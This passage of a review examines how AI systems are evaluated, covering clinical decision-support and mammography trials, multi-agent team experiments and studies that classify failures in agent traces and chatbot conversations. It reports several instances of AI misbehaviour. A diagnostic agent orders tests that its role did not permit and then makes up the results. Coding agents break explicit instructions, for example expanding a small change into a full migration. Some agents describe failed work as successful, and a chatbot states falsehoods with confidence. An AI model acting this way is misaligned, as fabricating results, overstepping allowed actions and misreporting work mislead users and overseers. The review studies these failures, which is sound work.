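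Fourteen days may also have been too short, since treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. But a longer follow-up would reveal a benefit only if the two groups received different care, and the trial found no clear difference in new diagnoses or treatment of high blood pressure. The same was true of malnutrition in children and of correct antibiotic use.

Better clinical decisions also may not lead to better outcomes. In the quality study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Most of those errors evidently made no difference that patients would notice within days. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston notes that many people who visit primary care would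 recover anyway, so better clinical reasoning may change little.

Better notes could also exaggerate the improvement in care. AI Consult reads the notes and flags what is missing, and its interface let clinicians copy suggestions into the record. A physician grading that record, even without knowing the study group, may therefore be grading the model's contribution, whether or not the clinician examined or treated the patient differently.

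Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whose clinicians gave them inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. Someone who came for an antibiotic and got one may go home satisfied. If a clinic counted patients who went elsewhere as failures, it would reward bad prescribing.

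Clinicians, like the public, left much of the advice unused. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the reviewers thought the clinicians' response was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. The effect on patients might have been larger if clinicians had followed more of the good alerts.

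The low number of failures is enough to explain why the trial was inconclusive. We don't know how much benefit a bigger trial would find, but the large number of harmless errors suggests that it may be small for the average visit. The tool may help mainly in a few serious cases, which are also the hardest to count.

### A screening programme measured from end to end

Some trials have found clear benefits from AI at the level of the whole system. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

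The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the confidence interval (35% lower to 18% higher) was within that limit. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

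Sensitivity in this trial is a property of the AI, the radiologists and the rules that connect them. It also includes the cases that everyone missed. The position paper gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so sensitivity with AI is roughly:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Sensitivity would be 100% by definition if the denominator left out the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The support desk's sensitivity is 100% for the same reason, because its records treat every unflagged message as not urgent. The Swedish researchers avoided this error by waiting to see which women with a clear result turned out to have cancer.

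The formula also shows that most of the improvement came from extra cancers found at screening, and a smaller part from fewer cancers afterwards. Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. The position paper argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real gain. The trial did not test whether fewer women die.

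AI fits into breast screening more easily than into a conversation about symptoms. The mammogram contains the information the system needs, so patients don't have to decide what to mention. A trained reader receives the output, and a fixed procedure determines what happens next. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve a system designed this way, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that a worried person consults alone.

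### Harms that trials are too small to find

Randomisation makes trials the best way to learn whether an arrangement of models and people helps on average. Trials are much less informative about rare events, even when they are as large as the Swedish one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after that trial's first 80,033 women, the increase in cancers detected fell just short of statistical significance.

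Rare harms are harder still to detect. If a harm has probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate reasonably compatible with having seen nothing. The Penda trial's reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool among the trial's 4,693 patients, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,560. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, and a harm at that rate would affect more than 250 patients annually. This calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised such a harm.

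Following patients for longer also delays the results. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in 2021 and reported on interval cancers in 2026. A chatbot trial on that schedule would probably describe a model that was no longer available. Bean and colleagues collected their data within two months, but OpenAI had still withdrawn the GPT-4o version they tested by the time the results appeared.

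## Experiments on systems of several AI agents

At Penda's clinics, coaching, faster software and new instructions for the model arrived close together, so nobody could tell how much each had helped. Researchers have more control when AI agents do all the work, because they can rerun the same models on the same tasks and change only how the agents divide the work. If the success rate then changes by more than it does between repeated runs of the same setup, the division of work is the likely cause.

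### A diagnostic team made from the best parts

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested building a team of agents by picking the best model for each role. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis, and split diagnosis into three roles. One agent requested physical examinations, blood tests and scans, another labelled each blood result high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses.

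The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts and used half of the rest to test eight models, each doing the whole job alone. GPT-4o gathered information most efficiently, GPT-4.1 labelled the most blood results correctly (85.4%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the most correct diagnoses (78.0%). They combined these three models into a "Best of Breed" team, then tested it, 25 other teams and the eight single agents on the remaining 1,190 cases.

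The assembled team beat 20 of the other 25 teams on gathering information and 19 on labelling results, but only two on diagnosis. It diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best team and 75.6% for Gemini Flash working alone. In the best team, Gemini Flash did the gathering and labelling and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, nearly the opposite of the division their separate scores had suggested.

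The best of the 26 teams probably owes part of its lead over the assembled team to luck, but the lead is too wide for luck to explain all of it. The best team was right and the assembled team wrong in 174 cases, and the totals imply that the reverse happened in only about 58.

In 81 of those 174 cases, the assembled team invented a test result, and in another 63 it stopped gathering information too soon. GPT-4o sometimes finished without requesting something essential, such as a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. When Gemini Flash had too little information, it tried to order tests, which its role did not allow, and then made up the results. It did this in 165 of the 1,190 cases, while the best team invented results in five.

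Bedi and colleagues blame the handoffs between models. Gemini Flash had diagnosed well from information it gathered itself, but it adapted badly to another model's notes because models differ in what information they request and how they record it. The workflow also ran in one direction, so Gemini Flash could not send a case back with a question.

The paper's appendix includes teams that differ in only one role, which allows a partial test of this explanation:

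| Gathers | Labels | Diagnoses | Recommended information requested | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 73.2% |

Replacing only the agent that gathers information raised accuracy by at least five points. Replacing only the agent that diagnoses, Gemini Flash, with either of two other models raised it by three or four points. Gemini Flash had the best diagnosis score when working alone but was the worst of the three at diagnosing from GPT-4o's notes, which supports the researchers' account.

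Much of the problem came from the measure the researchers used to choose GPT-4o. It divides the share of recommended information that an agent requests by the number of tests it orders, so an agent can score well by ordering very little. Across all 34 systems, this measure had no significant correlation with diagnostic accuracy (a Spearman's rho of −0.057, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). GPT-4o also requested less of the recommended information when gathering it was its only role (46%) than when it did the whole job on the development cases (64%). The researchers had required at least 50% for selection, so GPT-4o would not have qualified on its performance in the team.

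A hospital could have avoided some of this by choosing a better measure, such as how well a fixed diagnosing agent performs with each gatherer's notes, but that measure already tests two parts together. The models are also old, the orchestration was simple, each role had a single selection metric, and all the cases came from one hospital. A newer model might detect and flag a missing scan. The experiment supports the claim that component scores can mislead a buyer more strongly than it supports ten points as the size of the effect.

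### When dividing the work helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has one agent in charge, in a decentralised team the agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines the two. Every version had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

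| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents. The relative effect ranged from an 81% gain in finance to a 70% loss in planning, so the average is little help in deciding whether to use a team.

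Financial analysis splits naturally among agents, since one can read a company's official filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left one agent to do all the necessary work. The messages between the agents also used up a budget that the single agent could use for thinking.

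Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule fits most of their results, and in a check on two of the benchmarks it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The 45% threshold is less certain than it looks, because it comes from two regression coefficients. One was not statistically significant, and the researchers treat the other as only a tentative pattern once they allow for having just six benchmarks.

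The study also reports that independent teams "amplify trace-level errors 17.2×". This figure is the researchers' estimate, based on the text of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

The equal budget matters too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, and found that single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that require combining several facts. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. An agent cannot recover facts about the original problem that were left out of the message it received, however it processes that message.

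Comparing one agent with a team on equal budgets is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps. The experiments don't rule out that four agents could finish a job that one cannot, and a company may care about that instead and be willing to pay four times as much for it.

### Coding agents that share a project

Software is a good test of coordination because automated tests can check the combined code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source projects. Each task is to add two features that can work together but often require changes to the same code. Either a single agent builds both features, or two agents build one each in separate copies of the project and can send each other messages. The researchers then merge the code and run the tests for both features.

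GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Exchanging messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so their edits merged without conflicts but produced an incorrect program.

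Later experiments used newer models and better-organised teams. The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports May results for GPT-5.5, and *Relic* (2026) compares three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks.

| Experiment | Model | One agent | Two agents as equals | Two agents, better organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | about 25% | – |
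| CooperBench | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| *Relic* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 of 47 | 13 of 47 | 28 of 47 |

In the better-organised GPT-5.5 teams, one agent led. It built its own feature, merged the other agent's work, fixed the conflicts and reran the tests. The agents also shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. In a smaller experiment, the team passed 31 of 50 tasks with all these aids, 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. The model was the same throughout, so a buyer could not have predicted these differences from GPT-5.5's coding score alone.

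In 32% of tasks, both agents in the pairs without a leader submitted identical code. They had copied each other's changes and ended up with one feature while losing the other. Most failures in both arrangements happened because the combined code would not run, which suggests that combining the work was the main difficulty. The report gives no token counts for these runs, so the leader's advantage may partly come from the extra work it did after its teammate had finished.

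*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the agents have no shared goal. Two developers each give an agent a separate request, and neither agent initially knows about the other. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. One piece of code can satisfy both requests, but the agents may replace the same line in incompatible ways.

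The November experiment covers 155 such pairs. When one Claude Opus 4.8 agent received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of the cases where the requests competed for the same code and 86% of the cases where two new pieces of code had to fit together. Two agents that did not know about each other satisfied both requests in 16% and 57% of these cases, respectively. Each agent usually passed the tests for its own request, so a model-level metric would have counted many of these failures as two successes.

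Where the requests competed for the same code, the researchers deliberately kept only pairs whose separate solutions failed when merged, so 16% is not an estimate of how often parallel coding succeeds in general. Unsurprisingly, agents fail to allow for a request they have never seen. It is more worrying that telling them another agent existed made no significant difference, and that a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents generally raised the right topics but read messages late, or agreed on a design and then built something else.

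*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues for planning who does what before the agents start, because they work so fast that a warning about a conflict may come after the damage is done. Mediratta and colleagues tried a simple schedule in which agents took turns. Pairs of agents using it succeeded on about half of the cases, but in a group of 100, each agent would have to wait for 99 others.

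Stronger models may cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while one small model's rate fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

### How much of the difference is chance

The same system can score differently from one run to the next, but all these comparisons assume that a change in the score comes from a change in the team. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench.

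The experiment tested a shared store where agents record failed attempts so that others can avoid them. One version of the system gave the agent a summary of past failures at the start. Another added a warning to a tool's reply whenever the agent had just repeated an action from a failed attempt, and a third did not use the store. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, and the agent attempted every task twice.

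On the first attempt, the store was empty. No version had any warnings to give, so all three sent the model essentially the same instructions and tools. Shared knowledge of failures therefore cannot explain any difference between their scores on that attempt.

The differences were still large. In the first run, the version with summaries succeeded where the version with warnings failed on 27 tasks, and the reverse happened on nine. This gap of 18 percentage points remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.012). A researcher who did not know that the store was empty could have published it as a benefit of summaries. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole experiment, the version with warnings did better by three points.

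The two versions with the most closely matched set-ups differed by ten points in one run and by zero in the other. Small random differences seem to grow during a conversation. Once the simulated customer words its first message differently, the agent is responding to a different conversation, and the two runs diverge.

In the first run, all three versions succeeded on 54% of tasks on the second attempt, when the store had failures to share. This does not show that sharing failures is useless, because the store could help only on tasks that had failed on the first attempt, and very few of those gave different results between versions.

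Combining both runs, the researchers estimate that the gap between matching versions is between −2 and +12 points. Seven of the ten published coordination gains they list are smaller than 12 points. The researchers acknowledge that those gains may still be real, because they come from other models and tasks. Even within their own study, the noise ranged from roughly zero on a small set of airline tasks to as much as 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 retail tasks.

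The 12-point figure is also not a fixed barrier, because random differences shrink in larger experiments. By the researchers' calculation, 110 tasks give a good chance (80%) of detecting a 15-point difference when both systems attempt the same tasks, but detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,000. Applied to the experiments above, this leaves the largest effects standing:

- The assembled diagnostic team's deficit of 9.7 points rests on 1,190 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 7.1 to 12.4 points.
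- The fall from 62% to 16% among coding agents is far larger than the noise, and similar gaps appeared with three other models.
- GPT-5.5's loss of five points when two equals replaced one agent is too small for about 650 tasks to settle. The gain from having a leader is only slightly larger, though it appeared in two versions of the team.
- *Relic*'s advantage of two tasks over a single agent is negligible.

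### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a far larger team solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The work took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether his unpublished work on related equations helped OpenAI, which denies that its staff or agents saw it. That dispute is about credit, and the result clearly shows that large numbers of agents can work together.

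Kim and colleagues had warned of a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, but their warning applied only to a fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial in their experiments. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 27 million times that average. The company told reporters that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science.

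The problem also suited a team because only one group had to succeed. Researchers gave different groups different versions of it, and a group that spent days on a dead end wasted computing time but did not harm the others' work. This resembles pass@k, where one success in many attempts is enough. When two coding agents build parts of one program, however, a mistake by either can spoil the result for both.

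OpenAI then translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every logical step. An invented step would fail this check no matter how many agents had accepted it, whereas nothing in the diagnostic team's workflow stopped Gemini Flash's invented test results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. That is much less work than checking the proof or reading millions of messages.

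It is less clear that the check helped the agents work together. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, did the translation and verification, which took another 17 hours after the agents had found their solution, so the full check could not have guided the search. OpenAI does not say whether the agents tested smaller steps in Lean during the search. Even without Lean, agents working on mathematics can often settle a disagreement by finding a specific error in an argument, an unusually reliable method that agents arguing over a disputed refund do not have.

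People also did some of the coordinating. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. The researchers' role was much like that of the lead agent in the GPT-5.5 teams, but on a larger scale.

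The 10,000 agents produced a remarkable result together, but OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller team or a single agent on the same budget, so it is unclear how many agents were needed. OpenAI also used an unreleased model, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to an improved version during the search.

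## Failures found in recorded agent runs and conversations

Success rates can show that one team of agents works worse than another, but they usually don't show what went wrong. Bedi and colleagues went through the cases their team of agents had misdiagnosed and learned that Gemini Flash was inventing test results. Other researchers have since done this kind of review on a much larger scale, with thousands of agent traces and 100,000 chatbot conversations.

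Most of these studies use the same method. A few people read a sample of the recordings, note what went wrong in each, and group the notes into categories. They revise the category definitions until further reading produces no new categories. An LLM judge then applies the categories to the remaining recordings, which are too many for people to read. The researchers compare the judge's labels with those from people or other judges.

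Simple agreement, like accuracy, can be misleading when failures are rare. In one check in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, a person passed 90 of 100 runs, and an LLM judge agreed with the person on 77. A judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed on 90. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

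κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that agreed on 77 runs had a kappa of 0.142, and a judge that passes every run would have a kappa of 0.

### MAST and where its traces come from

The most cited failure categories in this area come from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. The first covers system design, such as an agent ignoring the task's instructions or repeating a step. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input or failing to ask about something unclear. The third covers verification, such as stopping too early or checking the work incorrectly.

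The released data contain 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) reuses 1,048 of them and describes a run by a team called Magentic-One. One agent tried to download a video and extract information from it, but failed. The Orchestrator, the agent in charge, noticed the failure and replanned that part of the task. It told WebSurfer, an agent that operates a browser, to look for the information online, and this worked. The trace records these messages and actions, so a reader can see the error and the recovery, while the final score shows only a success.

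Papers report two sets of figures for MAST's groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes figures from an early version with just over 200 traces, while *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives those from the full release.

| Group | Share of all failures, early version | Share of traces affected, full release |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | 58.1% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 53.3% |
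| Verification | 21.3% | 55.2% |

The first column shows each group's share of all failures, so it adds up to 100%. The second counts traces, and one trace can have failures from all three groups. Verification failures look minor in the first column but about as common as the others in the second, so a MAST percentage is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it is a share of failures or of traces. In the full release, 75.3% of traces have at least one failure mode.

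The MAST traces come from agents attempting benchmark tasks, such as maths problems, multiple-choice exams and software repairs. No company or customer was depending on the results, and many of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. Later papers still sometimes use MAST as evidence about commercial systems. For example, *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) cites it while arguing that AI breaks down in "enterprise production environments".

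The data are also less useful for studying handoffs than their size suggests. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* excluded 38% of the traces from its analysis of how often a single handoff goes wrong. It left out 597 traces from one framework, AG2, because 95% of AG2's logs don't show when one agent stops and another starts, and another 30 because they came from a system with only one agent.

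In the remaining traces, runs with more handoffs were not clearly more likely to show misalignment. MetaGPT's runs nearly always had four handoffs, and 63% showed misalignment. Magentic-One's runs had a median of 17 handoffs, and 60% showed misalignment. If every handoff in a run had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would be about 22% for MetaGPT and 5% for Magentic-One. The two systems differ in design and attempted different tasks, so MAST cannot be used to derive a single failure rate per handoff that applies to other systems.

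MAST's categories may also fit some newer systems poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the teams in MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents belong to different people and keep their information private, some of MAST's failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot happen. New failures appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

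### Do people agree on the labels?

Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for the early traces, but their annotators had compared labels and refined the definitions over several rounds, so newcomers might agree less. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced MAST to four categories. Three annotators practised on examples, then labelled 536 failed runs of web tasks. Their kappa (a version for more than two people) was 0.62 for the main category. A fourth annotator then reviewed every run, and the final categories differed from the first three annotators' combined list in 21% of cases. In one disputed run, the agents had to find a distance and presented their answer as a route planner's result, although the planner had returned nothing.

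The same task can also fail differently from one run to the next. Luan and colleagues reran the failed tasks from the beginning, three times each, with the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, set to zero. The original failure recurred in 68% of the reruns, but only 41% of the tasks had the same failure in all three. A table of failure types based on one run per task therefore contains some of the same noise that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found in success rates.

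### Errors in runs that succeed

An error labelled in a failed run may not have caused the failure. One way to check is to label successful runs too, as *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) did with MAST's categories for an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it may well be important. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, as an agent exploring a problem often has to try something twice.

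Huang and colleagues looked for smaller errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. They found at least one in 75.2% of failed runs and 54.3% of successful ones. Often the agent that made the error noticed and fixed it, or found another way to do the job. In 17.6% of cases, the error went unaddressed and carried into later work.

They then tested whether these errors mattered by restarting runs just before an error, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. For MetaGPT, restarting with the original step rescued 1% of failed runs, and restarting with the corrected step rescued 47%. Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven set-ups. In another, a maths team, restarting with the original step rescued 42% of failed runs, and the correction added little. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections and was probably stronger than the models running the teams. Some rescues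 may therefore have happened because Gemini supplied a better answer, which would not show that the original error caused the failure.

### Debates that end in the wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) focused on teams of agents that debate. Three, five or seven agents first answered a question independently, then read each other's answers and explanations and could change their answers, usually for up to five rounds. The questions came from benchmarks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

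A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each of the 3,211 failures and suggested short descriptions of the errors. The researchers used more models and some manual editing to sort these descriptions into six broad categories and 26 detailed labels. They also labelled 500 debates that had reached the right answer.

| Category | All failed debates | Successful debates | Comparable failed debates |
|---|---|---|---|
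| Recovery: the group does not fix an error | 94.9% | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus: it agrees too early or keeps switching | 83.4% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination: roles or the moderator cause trouble | 53.0% | 14% | 53% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning or understanding of the task | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication: agents don't share or challenge points | 14.2% | 35% | 18% |

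(The last column leaves out coding tasks and matches the mix of questions in the successful sample.)

The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that still has its error at the end has failed to recover, and nearly every wrong answer after several rounds will fit that description. Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, but the group kept working from a mistaken reading of the question after someone had offered a correction in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones.

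Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the instructions for labelling failed debates were based on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. Communication errors appear more common in successes partly because labelling under the second set of instructions picked up minor lapses. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

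Some of their results need no labels, because the software logged every agent's answer in every round. When most agents started with the wrong answer, the group ended with the right one about a third of the time. When most started with the right answer, the group ended with a wrong one in about 9% of cases. When only a minority was correct, it changed the outcome 41% of the time in groups of three but only 12% of the time in groups of seven, where a lone dissenter has six others to persuade. This fits the earlier arithmetic on majority votes, in which a larger panel can make a shared error harder to overturn.

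Pitre and colleagues also measured how many failures someone has to read to find every category. A random sample of 50 failures contained all six broad categories and about 81% of the detailed labels. A sample of 500 contained 95% of the labels, and a sample of 2,000 contained 99%.

The broad categories predictably turned up quickly, since the researchers had chosen all six in advance and even the rarest appears in 14% of failures. Rare labels take longer to find. Agents misread a tool's output or a piece of evidence in only 14 of the 3,211 debates, so a sample of 50 would miss that label about 80% of the time. A company that reads 50 of its own traces will probably learn its most common problems, but it shouldn't conclude that a rare and dangerous one is absent.

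### Conversations that fail without a complaint

Unlike benchmark questions, most chatbot conversations have no right answer, so a judge must first decide whether anything went wrong. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The model labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure.

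| User's reaction | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did not react to any failure ("invisible") | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted to some failures but missed others ("mixed") | 5,557 | 9% |
| Reacted to the failure ("visible") | 7,632 | 12% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor that checks only for complaints, corrections and frustration would catch 12% of failures. The figure would be 21% if the monitor also caught the mixed conversations, where the user did object to something.

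They sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, and each of the three most common outnumbers all the visible failures combined. In "the walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they came for. In "the silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a slightly different question and neither side notices. In "the confidence trap", it states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Less common patterns include "the death spiral", where the user keeps correcting the chatbot and keeps getting much the same reply.

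Silent mismatches are especially associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development. Programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work, but someone who asks about history may never learn that the answer was wrong.

Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 conversations, each with one question and one answer, using newer models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4). The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Sonnet went ahead without asking a clarifying question in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original answers, but it gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%.

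Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this experiment could hardly have found anything else, because a user who sends only one message cannot object to the reply. The same problem affects the main sample, in which 63% of conversations had a single turn. In the longer conversations, the invisible share of failures was 50%, not 79%. A monitor that looks for complaints might therefore detect up to half of the failures in longer chats, which is poor but much better than 12%.

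The failure rates are also hard to reconcile. If 41.7% of all the single-turn chats in the main sample had failed, 98% of the longer conversations would have had to fail for the overall rate to reach 63%. That is implausible, so the two rates probably come from somewhat different samples or standards. The fall from 41.7% to under 10% is therefore a better measure of progress than a comparison with the 63%. Even that fall may overstate the improvement, because Opus 4.6 labelled its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and it may have missed mistakes it would make itself.

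### When a user simply leaves

The most common pattern in WildChat is also the hardest to verify. People stop writing when a chatbot has let them down, but also when they have what they need, and few say goodbye. Potts and Sudhof's definition requires an unmet goal, so an abrupt ending alone is not enough. But the judge has to decide from the transcript whether the last answer was adequate, without being able to ask the user.

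When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged raw transcripts, they agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. Potts and Sudhof then had models tag each conversation with small observations, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "the AI contradicts itself". The judges chose a pattern from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation. Agreement on walkaways rose to 91%, and kappa to 0.81.

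This shows that the two judges apply the definitions in the same way to the same report. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because both judges relied on the same set of tags, which they had helped to produce. If the tags wrongly recorded that the chatbot had missed the user's intention, both judges would probably repeat the mistake. Potts and Sudhof read samples themselves while developing the patterns, but report no accuracy figure against human labels. They explain that checking even one transcript properly can take extensive research.

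Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted only failures that the user objected to, which avoided guessing about silent users, and found 16,118. In 38% of these failures, the agent broke an explicit instruction. For example, one developer asked for a small change to let a database column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 23% of the failures, the agent misreported its own work, for example by wrongly describing it as successful.

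Another 27% were misread requests. In 44% of those, the developer had left out something important and the agent made a reasonable guess, much as the booking agent did with the missing departure airport.

Because the study counts only objections, it undercounts failures, missing cases where a developer deletes the agent's code and writes a better version without complaining. It also provides little information about how the episodes it does count end. The log showed a resolution in only 9% of them, and in most of the rest the developer may have fixed the problem elsewhere or given up.

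### What an LLM judge can miss

LLM judges can report too many failures. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to extract every well-supported episode and quote the evidence for each. It returned 29,896 episodes, but a second check by the same model kept only 53.9% of them. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

In many of the rejected cases, the judge had flagged behaviour that the developer had not minded. Such cases are false alarms in a study of visible failures, but Potts and Sudhof's judge has to look for failures to which the user did not react, so the transcript contains no objection to confirm them. Some of their invisible failures could therefore be answers that the user was happy with. The 46% that Tang and colleagues discarded cannot be applied to WildChat, because the tasks and instructions were different, but it shows how much an unchecked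 first pass can inflate a count.

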